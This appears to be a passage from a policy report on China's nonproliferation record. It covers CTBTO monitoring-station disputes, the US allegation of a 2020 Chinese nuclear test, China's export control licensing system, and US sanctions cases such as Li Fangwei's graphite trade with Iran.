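In April 2020 the U.S. State Department accused China of "blocking the flow of data" from its monitoring stations. A CTBTO spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that data from all five certified Chinese stations stopped in 2018, after testing and certification had finished. The data resumed in August 2019, she said, once the CTBTO and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts for the period after certification (Kimball 2020, *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*).

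China's foreign ministry replied on 16 April 2020 that China supported the treaty, was keeping to its testing moratorium and had made an important contribution to the Preparatory Commission. The ministry's spokesman did not address the missing data in the remarks Kimball quotes.

The two sides agree that the interruption happened but differ over its cause. The interruption lasted somewhere between seven and twenty months, and the American government, which receives the network's data, could have seen it directly. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, considers the break a normal part of certifying stations, which goes a little beyond what the spokeswoman said. The Lanzhou radionuclide station had been certified since December 2016, so its certification cannot explain why it stopped sending data in 2018, and a gap between contracts is a better explanation.

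The stations may have gone offline between contracts because their operators lacked the money or authority to continue, or because Beijing held back data to get better terms. The negotiating record is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which. Either way, China kept five working stations offline until it had the contracts it wanted, and it broke no treaty obligation.

A harsher suspicion is that China stopped the data to hide something. The State Department believed that China "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018", the year the data stopped. That wording could cover permitted activity, because the treaty allows experiments that do not start a self-sustaining chain reaction. Switching off Chinese stations would also have been a poor way to hide an explosion, since stations in neighbouring countries were still recording.

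### The alleged test of June 2020

The United States went further on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. The data dispute was over by then, and the Chinese stations had come back online ten months before the alleged test.

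That day the CTBTO (2026) said its network had detected nothing on 22 June 2020 that was consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Eleven days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said the alleged explosion had occurred at 9:18 GMT with a magnitude of about 2.75. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its network had recorded two very small seismic events at that time, twelve seconds apart. The coordinates it published for them are about 60 kilometres apart, in the region of China's old test site at Lop Nur.

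The two statements are compatible. The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. Both events were far below that, and Floyd said the data alone could not establish their cause.

NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a small signal from the region. The wave pattern could fit an explosion, but an earthquake can sometimes look the same, especially when only one good station has recorded it. NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. Yeaw was more certain, and said the signals pointed to a single explosion and were not typical of mining, according to Newsday.

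DiNanno also accused China of decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. A 2012 study by the US National Academies, which Liang cites, estimated that decoupling weakens the seismic signal by a factor of 20 to 40 in hard rock, the kind found at Lop Nur. A 400-ton explosion would then look like one of 10 to 20 tons. Decoupling could therefore explain why a real test would leave such a faint trace. It also makes the accusation hard to disprove, because a weak signal could come from either a muffled bomb or a minor earthquake.

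China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. It had some reason to call it a pretext, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that American testing would restart "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making his allegation. China's ambassador in Vienna also cited Floyd in his rebuttal, according to *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). But Floyd had said that the network could not identify explosions as small as the one alleged, so his statement did not clear China.

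The dispute was still unresolved in autumn 2026. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). The experiment imitated a decoupled nuclear explosion, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). By October the two governments were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Nobody had independently confirmed the American accusation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

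### Visitors and permanent sensors

China gives up more control over what is observed, and when, by hosting a seismic station than by admitting OPCW inspectors on routine visits. The inspectors give notice, see only plants that China has declared and leave within days. A seismic station runs continuously and records ground motion across a wide region, including motion caused by activity that China has never declared.

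Other countries also learn much less from a station than from an on-site inspection. On 22 June 2020 the network recorded the time, size and rough location of an event, but the data could not show what had happened. Inspectors at the site could have looked for a fresh tunnel or sampled the soil for radioactive gas.

A host government can limit inspections by delaying inspectors, bargaining over access or covering equipment. With a monitoring station, its main choices are whether to connect it and whether to keep it connected. Authenticated data are hard to alter without being noticed, and every signatory can see when a station stops sending data.

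Permanent sensors still require visits. The radionuclide stations in Beijing and Guangzhou are manual, so staff have to handle the air samples. In 2025 the CTBTO arranged repair or maintenance visits to the radionuclide stations in Lanzhou and Guangzhou, and China's two primary seismic stations were under renovation. Many other countries' stations needed similar work that year, so the work in China is not a sign of obstruction.

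A monitoring station's location matters as much as whether a country accepts it. The station that recorded the 2020 signals was in Kazakhstan, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). It is less than 900 kilometres from the published coordinates, while the nearest certified seismic station in China, at Lanzhou, is more than 1,300 kilometres away. China did not choose that distance alone, because the treaty lists every station's location. But Yeaw said that in talks China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows to its own test site in Nevada. If his account is right, China has accepted permanent stations at the places named in the treaty but not near the site that other governments most want to watch.

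## Which agencies decide, and how a licence is granted

China's Ministry of Commerce issues most licences for dual-use exports, but other ministries and the military review many of the applications. A few kinds of goods have separate licensing processes. Since December 2024 a single regulation has covered most dual-use items. Chinese officials have begun to use the system against Japanese defence institutes and American buyers of drones, while still citing non-proliferation.

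### Who reviews what

The division of work in the table comes from *China's Export Controls*, a 2021 white paper by the State Council Information Office. The last column gives the rules that apply now.

| Goods | Lead office | Reviews with | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors, nuclear material and related equipment | China Atomic Energy Authority and Ministry of Commerce | Other departments | Nuclear export regulations (2006 version) |
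| Nuclear dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | China Atomic Energy Authority | 2024 regulation |
| Biological dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | Agriculture and health authorities | 2024 regulation |
| Other dual-use chemicals | Ministry of Commerce | None named | 2024 regulation |
| Controlled chemicals | MIIT | Ministry of Commerce, on which firms may export | 1995 regulations |
| Missile-related dual-use goods | Ministry of Commerce | SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department | 2024 regulation |
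| Complete missiles and other arms | SASTIND and the Equipment Development Department | Other departments | Arms export regulations |

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) regulates the defence industry. The Equipment Development Department belongs to the Central Military Commission.

The foreign ministry negotiates the treaties and hears other governments' complaints, but it doesn't lead on any of these goods, and another office always issues the licence. It takes part in a standing consultation on dual-use licence applications with the commerce ministry, MIIT, SASTIND, the atomic energy authority and the military's equipment department.

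Licensing is split most awkwardly for chemicals. Huang's 2012 study for the British government described two channels. The CWC implementation office in MIIT licensed the treaty's chemicals and the ten that China added in 1998, while the commerce ministry licensed equipment, technology and the chemicals added in 2002. A company selling both a controlled chemical and the vessel to process it therefore dealt with two offices, although they shared a computer network for joint reviews.

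When agencies disagree over a major arms deal, the case goes up to the State Council and the Central Military Commission. Huang found that the military does not always win. In 2008, for example, China's leaders cancelled a controversial arms shipment to Zimbabwe.

### How reorganisations moved the work

In the early 1990s, some sellers approved their own exports. The state nuclear company approved its subsidiaries' sales with "ratification documents" instead of licences, according to Xu. The trade ministry and customs had limited control over exports from the former military-industry ministries, and the foreign ministry did not always hear about sensitive sales.

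The trade ministry became the Ministry of Commerce in 2003. The atomic energy authority, which had been separate from the nuclear company since the 1998 reorganisation, moved under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) in 2008. In 2014 the commerce ministry merged two divisions into one export control bureau, with separate units for licensing and investigation. The foreign ministry set up a non-proliferation division the same year, and it has posted non-proliferation attachés to key countries.

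These changes took licensing away from the companies that profit from exports. But the commerce ministry, like MIIT, still has an interest in growth, because it also promotes trade.

### One application under the 2024 regulation

Suppose a company in eastern China wants to sell a filament-winding machine to a maker of gas cylinders in Indonesia. The machine wraps carbon fibre around a form. Factories use it to make gas cylinders, but it can also make rocket motor cases and rotors for uranium centrifuges.

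The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) requires the company to first work out whether the control list covers its machine. If it cannot tell, it can send the specifications to the commerce ministry, which must reply promptly but has no fixed deadline. A machine that falls just short of the listed specifications may still need a licence under the catch-all in the *Export Control Law of China* (2020), passed by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. The catch-all applies if the exporter knows or should know that a sale could endanger national security or interests, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or serve terrorism.

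The company then chooses a type of licence. A single-item licence covers one shipment to one user and lasts at most a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments for up to three years, but the exporter needs a working compliance system, a record of exporting the item and fairly stable customers. This is a first sale, so the company applies for a single-item licence.

The exporter normally applies through provincial officials, who forward the application to Beijing. It includes identity documents, the contract, a technical description, and papers certifying the end user and end use. The buyer must promise not to change the use or pass the machine on without the ministry's permission. The ministry can also ask for a certificate from the Indonesian government. In risky cases, the Chinese embassy must also verify the papers, according to the 2021 white paper.

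The ministry has 45 working days, about nine weeks, to decide, either alone or with other departments. Time spent consulting experts or visiting the exporter or buyer does not count towards this limit. This machine has both nuclear and missile uses, so the atomic energy authority, SASTIND and the military's equipment department would all have reason to examine the sale. Officials must consider eight factors, including national security, China's international obligations, the destination, the end user and the exporter's credit record.

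If a sale would significantly affect national security and interests, the ministry must refer it to the State Council, or to the State Council and the Central Military Commission together, and no deadline then applies. The regulation does not define a significant effect or specify which cases need the military's approval. The ministry would probably decide for itself on the sale of one machine to an ordinary cylinder factory, but it might have to refer a sale to a foreign rocket maker.

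Customs officers will not release the machine without the licence. If the company declared it as ordinary textile equipment but officers had evidence that it might be a controlled item, they would have to question the company. They could also ask the ministry to identify the machine, and would hold it in the meantime.

After the sale, the company must report the machine's shipment, arrival, installation and use, and keep its records for at least five years. If it learns that the buyer may have resold the machine or changed its use, it must stop exporting and tell the ministry. The ministry can itself check on the buyer, but Chinese officials cannot enter an Indonesian factory without cooperation. They can, however, restrict future sales. If a buyer does not cooperate, they can put it on a watch list, which rules out general licences and removes the 45-day limit. If a buyer breaks its promises,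 they can put it on a control list, and Chinese exporters then need special approval to sell it the dual-use items concerned.

### From four sets of rules to one

The commerce ministry drafted the Export Control Law, and the legislature's Standing Committee passed it in October 2020 after three readings, according to NPC Observer's *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China*. The older regulations stayed in force under it until the 2024 regulation repealed four of them, which covered nuclear dual-use goods, missile items, biological goods, and certain chemicals and related equipment.

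The consolidation is incomplete because reactors and nuclear material, arms, and controlled chemicals still have their own regulations. For controlled chemicals, MIIT applies the newer law and regulation only where the 1995 text has gaps. The State Council probably kept the chemical rules separate because they also govern production, use and reporting under the CWC. Moving export control to another ministry would have separated it from the records MIIT uses for China's declarations.

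The new law helps China carry out its treaty duties in several ways. Its catch-all drops the word "directly", which had narrowed the missile and biological rules. Because the catch-all is now in a law passed by the legislature, officials have a firmer basis for blocking a suspicious sale. The definition of an export now includes providing a controlled item to a foreigner inside China, which closes a gap that Xu pointed out in 2019. Investigators can seize goods and check bank accounts themselves, whereas some agencies previously had to call the police. The law also covers goods passing through China and companies that knowingly ship or finance an illegal export.

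The maximum fines rose steeply. Under the 2002 rules, a company that illegally exported biological equipment worth 10 million yuan (about US$1.5 million today) could lose its illegal income and be fined at most 250,000 yuan. The minimum fine for the same sale is now 50 million yuan.

But some duties became less explicit. Buyers of nuclear dual-use goods once had to promise not to use them in nuclear explosives or in facilities outside IAEA safeguards. The 2024 regulation does not mention safeguards and requires only the commitments that the ministry asks for. Officials can still demand the old promise, but foreign governments can no longer cite a published rule that requires it.

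The State Council also dropped the outright ban on exports that the exporter knew were for biological weapons. Under the general catch-all, such an exporter must apply for a licence, which officials would presumably refuse. The Biosecurity Law still forbids helping anyone acquire biological weapons, so the change mainly makes the rules less clear.

The military's formal role also grew. Officials can now refer any dual-use export, including biological goods, to the Central Military Commission. The 2002 rules had left biological goods to the State Council.

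### Visits by foreign governments

Exporting countries sometimes send officials abroad to check that a buyer is using sensitive equipment as it promised. Article 38 of the 2024 regulation requires a Chinese person or company to tell the commerce ministry at once if a foreign government asks for a visit or on-site inspection related to export controls. The person or company may not accept, or promise to accept, without the ministry's consent.

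Under Article 43, a company that accepts anyway receives a warning and a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about US$74,000). In serious cases the fine is between 500,000 and 3 million yuan, and in the worst cases the commerce ministry can order the company to suspend operations. China offers its own supervision instead. A Chinese importer that wants an official end-use certificate for its foreign supplier must accept checks by the ministry.

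The two articles probably do not apply to inspectors from the OPCW or the IAEA. The articles mention only "foreign governments", while Article 7 of the same regulation lists international organisations separately from countries, so the drafters could have named them here too. A routine OPCW inspection also checks a declaration about a plant, not an export, and MIIT's 2018 rules require the plant to admit the inspectors.

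A request from an international body about an export would be harder. If a UN sanctions panel asked a Chinese company who had bought a shipment of machine tools, Article 38 as worded would not apply to the panel. Article 32 of the Export Control Law might, because it forbids anyone in China to give export control information to parties overseas if this may endanger national security or interests. "Parties overseas" is broad enough to include an international organisation, and Chinese officials would decide whether the disclosure posed such a danger.

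The wording would matter a good deal if a future agreement relied on foreign government officials visiting China to check exports. A Chinese company could not admit them on its own authority, even if it wanted to. The commerce ministry could consent to each visit, or the government could write an exception.

### Non-proliferation and strategic rivalry

The Chinese government's 2021 white paper opposed discriminatory restrictions and the abuse of export controls. The law firm Baker McKenzie's commentary, *China's Export Control White Paper and Its Attitude Toward Foreign Sanctions Compliance*, took this as a sign that China was unlikely to build unilateral controls as extensive as America's. China's measures in 2026 make that forecast look doubtful.

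On 29 June 2026 the commerce ministry put 20 Japanese entities on its control list and 20 more on its watch list, after a similar round in February. Those added to the control list include the National Institute for Defense Studies, three military research centres and several Mitsubishi-affiliated defence contractors, according to China Daily's *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (2026). Chinese companies may not sell them any dual-use item, and foreign companies may not pass them items that originated in China. For those on the watch list, the ministry will refuse any sale that would strengthen Japan's armed forces.

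The ministry cited national security and "international obligations such as non-proliferation", according to Xinhua's *China adds 20 Japanese entities to export control list* (2026). Its spokesperson accused Japan of "neo-militarism", deploying offensive weapons and launching missiles beyond its borders. China Daily also quotes the ministry as saying it wants to stop Japan from possessing nuclear weapons.

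Japan protested to China over the addition of 20 Japanese companies to China's export control list. Sputnik's *日本内阁：日本就日本20家公司被列入出口管制名单向中国提出抗议* (2026), a report from Russia's state news agency, traces the restrictions to a dispute over Taiwan. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Takaichi Sanae, said that Japan's military could be allowed to act in collective self-defence if China used force against the island. Relations then worsened, and China cancelled flights and restricted dual-use exports.

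The non-proliferation justification is weak. Japan belongs to the NPT and accepts full-scope safeguards, and no treaty requires China to refuse these sales. The missiles and deployments the spokesperson complained about are conventional. National security is a more convincing justification, because governments commonly refuse to supply a rival's armed forces. Chinese law also lets the ministry list any buyer that may endanger national security or interests, without having to show a link to weapons of mass destruction.

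China's reasons were clearer in August 2026, when it tightened controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States. The commerce ministry again cited non-proliferation (Xinhua, *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S*, 2026), but it announced the controls as part of a package of countermeasures. *China announces countermeasures against Washington* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reports that the ministry was responding to an American ban on Chinese drones and to import restrictions on 43 Chinese companies over forced labour. The Export Control Law explicitly allows countermeasures against countries that abuse export controls, so the ministry had little need to cite non-proliferation.

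The drone rules that China announced on 19 October fit the rivalry explanation less well, because they apply to every destination. Exporters now need licences for drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more, and for certain engines, autopilots and radio equipment. The ministry also relaxed controls on drones that fly for between 30 minutes and three hours and can handle strong gusts. Exporters can now file details before each shipment of these drones instead of applying for a licence (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). An aviation editor whom Chen quotes explained that such drones have become common in farming and power-line inspection.

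The same announcement introduced controls on tunnel-boring machines, which are much harder to connect with a weapons treaty. Chinese manufacturers have nearly 70% of the world market, so the licences give Beijing leverage over other countries' construction projects. A researcher at a commerce ministry institute told Chen that the machines have clear military uses and that the controls are not a ban.

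The drone rules also affect Russia, which China has little wish to offend. Some of the engines they cover power the Shahed attack drones that Russia assembles for its war in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *China Tightens Export Controls on Drone Parts Used by Russia* (2026). Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, thanked China but said that some critical parts were still uncontrolled, and asked for strict enforcement. Chinese officials can still license sales to Russian buyers, so the rules will restrain Russia only if those officials reject applications.

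## Enforcement and US sanctions on Chinese firms

A licensing system restrains only firms that apply for licences or fear the penalty for not applying. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a country's rules forbid and what its officials stop or punish. Since 1991 the United States has repeatedly sanctioned Chinese firms over exports to Iran, Pakistan and other countries, and some American officials have accused the Chinese government of deliberately allowing this gap. China replies that the sanctions are unilateral and based on American law.

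### Why a shipment gets through

An unlicensed shipment of missile parts from a Chinese port has at least five possible explanations, and more than one can apply.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Weak capacity | Officials miss shipments to all kinds of buyers, but act quickly once someone gives them a name |
| Unlisted goods | The goods fall just outside the control list, and the trade shrinks when the list grows |
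| Brokers and front companies | The same people and addresses reappear under new company names |
| Local protection | Beijing orders action, and local officials fail to carry it out |
| Official tolerance | Beijing knows the seller and the goods, has the power to act, and leaves the seller in business for years |

Huang pointed out in 2012 that enforcement usually lags behind declared policy, including in Western countries, and that China was at an earlier stage than the established members of the supplier groups.

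Capacity was a problem in 2005, when the Arms Control Association called enforcement the weakest link in China's system. Customs had 46,000 officials to watch one of the world's longest borders, and the post at Dandong, on the North Korean border, lacked basic equipment for scanning vehicles and large containers. Customs, the police, local governments and the commerce ministry shared responsibility for handling violations, and Beijing relied mainly on foreign intelligence to discover them. The Export Control Law has since given Chinese investigators wider powers. But weak capacity is a much better explanation for a missed shipment than for inaction against a firm whose name and address Beijing already has.

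### What a count of sanctions measures

Kan lists the US proliferation sanctions on people and companies in China from 1991 to 2014. The table below groups them by the date they took effect.

| US president | Days on which new sanctions took effect |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush (from 1991) | 1 |
| Bill Clinton (1993–2001) | 2 |
| George W. Bush (2001–2009) | 20 |
| Barack Obama (2009 to the end of 2014) | 16 |

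Kan's own figure for the Obama years is 18 because it counts two days twice, when the United States used two legal authorities against the same targets. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) lists eight rounds of sanctions between June 2023 and May 2025, four of them within an eleven-week period in 2025.

China's conduct seems to have improved after the 1990s, even though the table shows ten times as many sanctions in the following decade. The M-11 missile deliveries and the sale of ring magnets to Pakistan both date from the first half of the 1990s. According to the Congressional Research Service, US government reports indicate that China cut back its nuclear and missile transfers significantly during that decade, and that the Chinese government itself no longer takes part in nuclear proliferation or transfers complete missile systems. Most of the later sanctions concern parts,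 materials and equipment that Chinese companies sold.

American policy explains much of the jump. The Clinton administration preferred to bargain, and waived missile sanctions in return for Chinese promises. The Bush administration imposed sanctions repeatedly, and had a new law to use, the Iran Nonproliferation Act of 2000. The act covered transfers to Iran of anything on a multilateral control list, and of other goods that could contribute materially to weapons programmes. Twelve of the 20 sanctions dates under Bush involve that law or its successor.

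Washington has also softened sanctions when they became expensive. In September 2003 it sanctioned NORINCO, a state-owned arms company, over missile technology. The law would also have blocked imports from other Chinese producers; one estimate put these imports at about $12 billion. The Bush administration waived that part for a year, kept extending the waiver and made it permanent in 2007.

On 29 September 2026, the United States sanctioned 13 individuals and entities, some of them in China and Hong Kong, for helping Iran obtain weapons and components. *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) describes the sanctions as part of a campaign of economic pressure meant to push Iran into talks on ending the war. A higher count of sanctions in 2026 could therefore reflect only increased US pressure on Iran.

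The count also depends on intelligence, because the United States can sanction only the sales it detects and is willing to reveal. It also leaves out shipments that the two governments stop quietly. In 2004 John Bolton, a senior American official, said China had helped block chemicals that could have been used in North Korea's nuclear weapons programme.

The entries also differ greatly in seriousness. On one day in January 2011 the United States listed 20 Hong Kong companies that apparently had links to Iran. Other entries cover gasoline sales to Iran, North Korean bank officials in Beijing, and paint for the second Chashma reactor in Pakistan. About half of the Chinese entities that the Bush administration sanctioned were repeat offenders. One trader, Li Fangwei, and his companies account for 14 entries between 2004 and 2014.

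Outsiders often cannot check the basis for a sanctions entry. The State Department's 2022 compliance report mentioned sanctions on three Chinese entities for sensitive transfers but gave no further details (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022, *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*). The department's 2024 and 2025 editions did not discuss Chinese missile transfers, although sanctions over such transfers continued. Readers might therefore conclude that the problem had gone away or was getting worse, depending on whether they relied on those reports or counted sanctions.

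### The penalties China has announced

China has made very little public about its own penalties for export control violations. In 2004 it announced for the first time that it had found companies guilty of such violations. The two companies were both in the chemical industry, and the Arms Control Association found no specific information about what they had done or how China had punished them.

Leaked US diplomatic cables report that Chinese officials privately told the United States they had detained cargoes, confiscated goods and closed a company. If those accounts are true, China enforced its rules more often than its public announcements suggest. But secret penalties do little to deter other exporters, who never hear about them.

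### Li Fangwei and the graphite trade

Li Fangwei, also known as Karl Lee, ran a trading company called LIMMT in the north-eastern port of Dalian. According to Arnold and Salisbury's *Can the U.S. Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* (2023), he came to the US government's attention around 2000 as a middleman supplying the organisation that runs Iran's solid-fuel missile programme. By 2014 American officials were calling him the "principal supplier" to Iran's ballistic missile programme.

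Li's goods included graphite, tungsten alloys, high-strength steel, gyroscopes and accelerometers. Krzyzaniak (2023) explains in *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* that dense, fine-grained graphite resists heat well enough for use in rocket nozzles and the nose tips of missile re-entry vehicles.

Some of these goods almost certainly needed a Chinese licence. Most graphite is an ordinary industrial material, but the MTCR controls certain grades, and China's 2002 missile list was virtually identical to the MTCR's. By March 2009 LIMMT had already supplied Iran with graphite cylinders, tungsten powder and tungsten-copper ingots, some of which the MTCR controlled, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *State Department Cables*. China widened its graphite controls in December 2023 to cover three "high-sensitivity" categories with uses in batteries, semiconductors and aerospace,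 according to China Justice Observer's *China's MOFCOM Updates Graphite Export Controls* (2023).

Washington first raised LIMMT with Beijing in February 2006. In March 2007, a Chinese foreign ministry official said that enforcement against Li was under way and promised to report the results, according to a leaked U.S. State Department (2007) cable. In another leaked U.S. State Department (2007) cable, from later that year, a more senior official, Zhang, said that LIMMT had broken China's export regulations, and that since 2003 China had detained four of the company's graphite shipments to Iran and stopped several other attempts. He described LIMMT's owner as a former government official using his old connections.

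If Zhang's dates are right, China may have begun intercepting Li's graphite before the United States first complained. But Britain and Israel had also raised the case, so China may have had help finding the shipments.

In 2008 a Chinese official told American diplomats that China was at the "final stage of punishing" LIMMT. Customs had confiscated goods, and Beijing had closed the company and taken away its right to export, as Washington had asked. But the diplomats had new information that LIMMT was still supplying Iran, according to a leaked U.S. State Department (2008) cable describing the exchange.

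That November the United States asked China to stop a delivery of gyroscopes and accelerometers to the Iranian defence ministry's representative in Beijing. It also repeated a request for a written summary of China's action against LIMMT, according to another leaked message, the U.S. State Department's *Cablegate*.

The United States then used its own sanctions and courts. In April 2009 the US Treasury sanctioned Li, and prosecutors in New York charged him with 118 offences connected with his use of the city's banks. A leaked U.S. State Department (2009) cable describes the two steps as coordinated. It also reports that when an American diplomat delivered the news in Beijing, a foreign ministry official answered that "China's business is its own business" and that China would apply its "very strict export control laws".

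Li stayed in business. In April 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice announced federal charges, alleging that since 2006 he had used front companies for more than 165 transactions in U.S. dollars, worth about $8.5 million. Many of the companies had the same address as LIMMT, or a close variant of it. The United States seized nearly $6.9 million and offered up to $5 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. RFE/RL reported that China's foreign ministry spokesman, Qin Gang, rejected the charges the next day and said that China firmly opposed the unilateral use of American domestic law to sanction Chinese companies and individuals.

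Chinese court records suggest that parts of the Chinese state were working against each other. Daniel Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, found that in 2015 and 2016 Li's network sued Chinese companies to force them to complete sales. Some suppliers had objected that the goods posed a proliferation risk, and in some cases local export control officials had intervened. Li's companies used loopholes in commercial law to press their claims anyway, and also sought lost profits. In 2018 local authorities did order his graphite company to stop work, but on environmental grounds.

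Li may have gone to prison in 2019. A 2023 German documentary relied on a neighbour who said he was in jail, a brother who could not reach him, and a quickly reversed edit to his Chinese Wikipedia page. Krzyzaniak calls this evidence circumstantial. Arnold and Salisbury think a secret deal between the Trump administration and Beijing was probably responsible.

Li's business appears to have continued after his career ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Xiangjiang Qiao* (2023) accuses an employee of the graphite company of evading US sanctions on Iran from March 2019 to September 2022. According to Krzyzaniak, the scheme involved missile-grade graphite, and Li's younger brother owns 76% of the company. A film crew found the factory deserted in August 2021, but the company was still legally registered in 2023 and had at least eight employees.

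### A state company under the same pressure

The United States sanctioned NORINCO seven times between May 2003 and December 2005. Kan's table, which runs to the end of 2014, lists no later sanctions on the company. By 2006 sanctioned Chinese defence companies were seeking American training in export control. NORINCO set up an internal compliance programme, and its president signed a statement on non-proliferation in December 2008.

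NORINCO had more reason to change than Li did. The sanctions barred NORINCO's products from the United States, and the Chinese state, which owned the company, could give it direct orders. Li could close one company and trade through another. The comparison suggests that American sanctions work better on a large firm with legitimate business to lose than on a broker.

NORINCO's improvement had limits. In July 2011 it and two other Chinese arms companies tried to sell weapons worth $200 million to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya, despite UN sanctions. One of the other two, China Precision Machinery Import/Export Corporation, was under new US proliferation sanctions by February 2013. Beijing cannot as easily blame weak customs posts or obscure brokers when the seller is a state arms company.

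### Propellant ingredients for Iran

On 29 April 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned five entities based in China for their part in a network that bought ballistic missile propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Two weeks later it sanctioned six more, along with four Chinese individuals, for helping Iran make critical missile materials in Iran.

The Chinese rule that applied depends on the propellant ingredients, which the Congressional Research Service does not name. Solid rocket fuel needs an oxidiser, a chemical that supplies oxygen for burning. The usual one, ammonium perchlorate, is on the MTCR's list, but a factory can make it from salts with ordinary industrial uses. A Chinese company that shipped a listed oxidiser without a licence broke the law. An unlisted salt needed a licence only under the catch-all in the 2020 Export Control Law. The seller might argue that it thought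 the buyer was an ordinary chemical trader, or that the missiles would carry conventional warheads.

Beijing can stop sales of unlisted goods when it wants to. In 2007 the United States objected to exports of a chemical that Chinese law did not prohibit, and Zhang told the American ambassador that China had persuaded the companies to stop "in light of U.S. concerns". The Congressional Research Service mentions no Chinese investigation or penalty after the 2025 sanctions. There may still have been one, since China kept most of what it did about LIMMT private.

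The sanctions did not end the trade. An April 2026 State Department report, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said entities in China were Iran's primary source for a range of goods used in its missile programme. In September The Wall Street Journal reported that about 1,300 air shipments of dual-use drone and missile parts had gone from China to Iran's Defence Ministry in the first half of 2026. It based the figure on Iranian customs data, according to The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year*. The goods included GPS devices, motors and other electronics. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly receiving dual-use components, military intelligence from China* says they also included chemical compounds.

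If the data are genuine, they are better evidence of trade than a sanctions announcement, because they record deliveries at the receiving end. They also make weak capacity a poor explanation, because Chinese customs could hardly have overlooked an average of about seven shipments a day, many of them to a country at war.

The figure is much weaker evidence that anyone broke Chinese law. Many motors and GPS receivers are dual-use but are not on any control list. China announced its latest licensing rules for drone engines, autopilots and radio equipment only in October, after these deliveries. Parts for conventional drones may also fall outside the catch-all unless Chinese officials decide that the sale endangers national security or serves terrorism. The trade could therefore have been largely legal in China, and Beijing could still have known about it and chosen to allow it.

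### Testing the American charge and the Chinese reply

Vann Van Diepen, a former US State Department official, accused China of wilful neglect in 2017. He said that even if the Chinese state did not sponsor the transfers, it had not devoted the effort or resources to stopping them, and after 20 years "it becomes a choice". In 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators that Chinese firms sometimes acted on their own and that in other cases the government condoned their actions.

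Li's case supports Van Diepen. By 2007 at the latest, Beijing knew who Li was and what he sold, and had concluded that he was breaking Chinese rules. It had the power to detain his goods and close his company, and said it had done both. Yet he was still trading seven years later. His front companies made him harder to stop, but not very hard, because many of them shared an address. Zhang's remark about old government connections suggests that local officials protected Li, which may explain the first few years. It explains the later years less well, because the central government could have overruled officials in Dalian.

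The Institute for Science and International Security's *Karl Lee Network Procures Controlled Materials for Iran's Ballistic Missile* goes further and calls China "complicit" in Iran's procurement. It cites China's willingness to violate US law, but this is a poor argument because US law does not bind the Chinese government. Neglect fits the evidence better than complicity. If the confiscations and detained shipments happened as Chinese officials described, they count against complicity, because a government that wanted Iran to have Li's graphite would have had little reason to seize it.

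China's reply correctly describes the legal basis of the American cases. The 2014 charges against Li are for sanctions evasion, fraud and money laundering through American banks. A Chinese trader could commit those offences while selling goods that China's export controls do not cover.

Objecting to American law does not answer the whole case against him or explain why China took so long to enforce its own regulations. The U.S. Department of Justice said that the United Nations had also banned the transfer of some of his goods to Iran because the Nuclear Suppliers Group controlled them. Security Council sanctions bind China. More importantly, a Chinese official said that LIMMT had broken Chinese regulations.

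China's reply is more convincing for the 2025 and 2026 shipments, at least until someone establishes what the chemicals and electronics were. It would be even more convincing if China said which goods it had checked and why they needed no licence.

A better measure than the number of sanctions would be what China does, and how quickly, after another government gives it the name of a suspect. In Li's case, about 13 years passed between Washington's first complaint and his reported imprisonment. One case is too few to generalise from, and governments keep most such exchanges secret. Li's case is public in detail largely because someone leaked the cables.

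## Why China moved from critic to adopter

In 1968 the Chinese government rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a plot by the superpowers. By the end of 2002 it had joined the treaty and published export rules for nuclear, chemical, biological and missile goods. Researchers attribute the change to American pressure, to what Chinese officials learned in international bodies, or to China's own interests. The evidence suggests that China joined the main treaties largely for its own reasons, but that its nuclear and missile export rules followed American demands.

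### The case against non-proliferation

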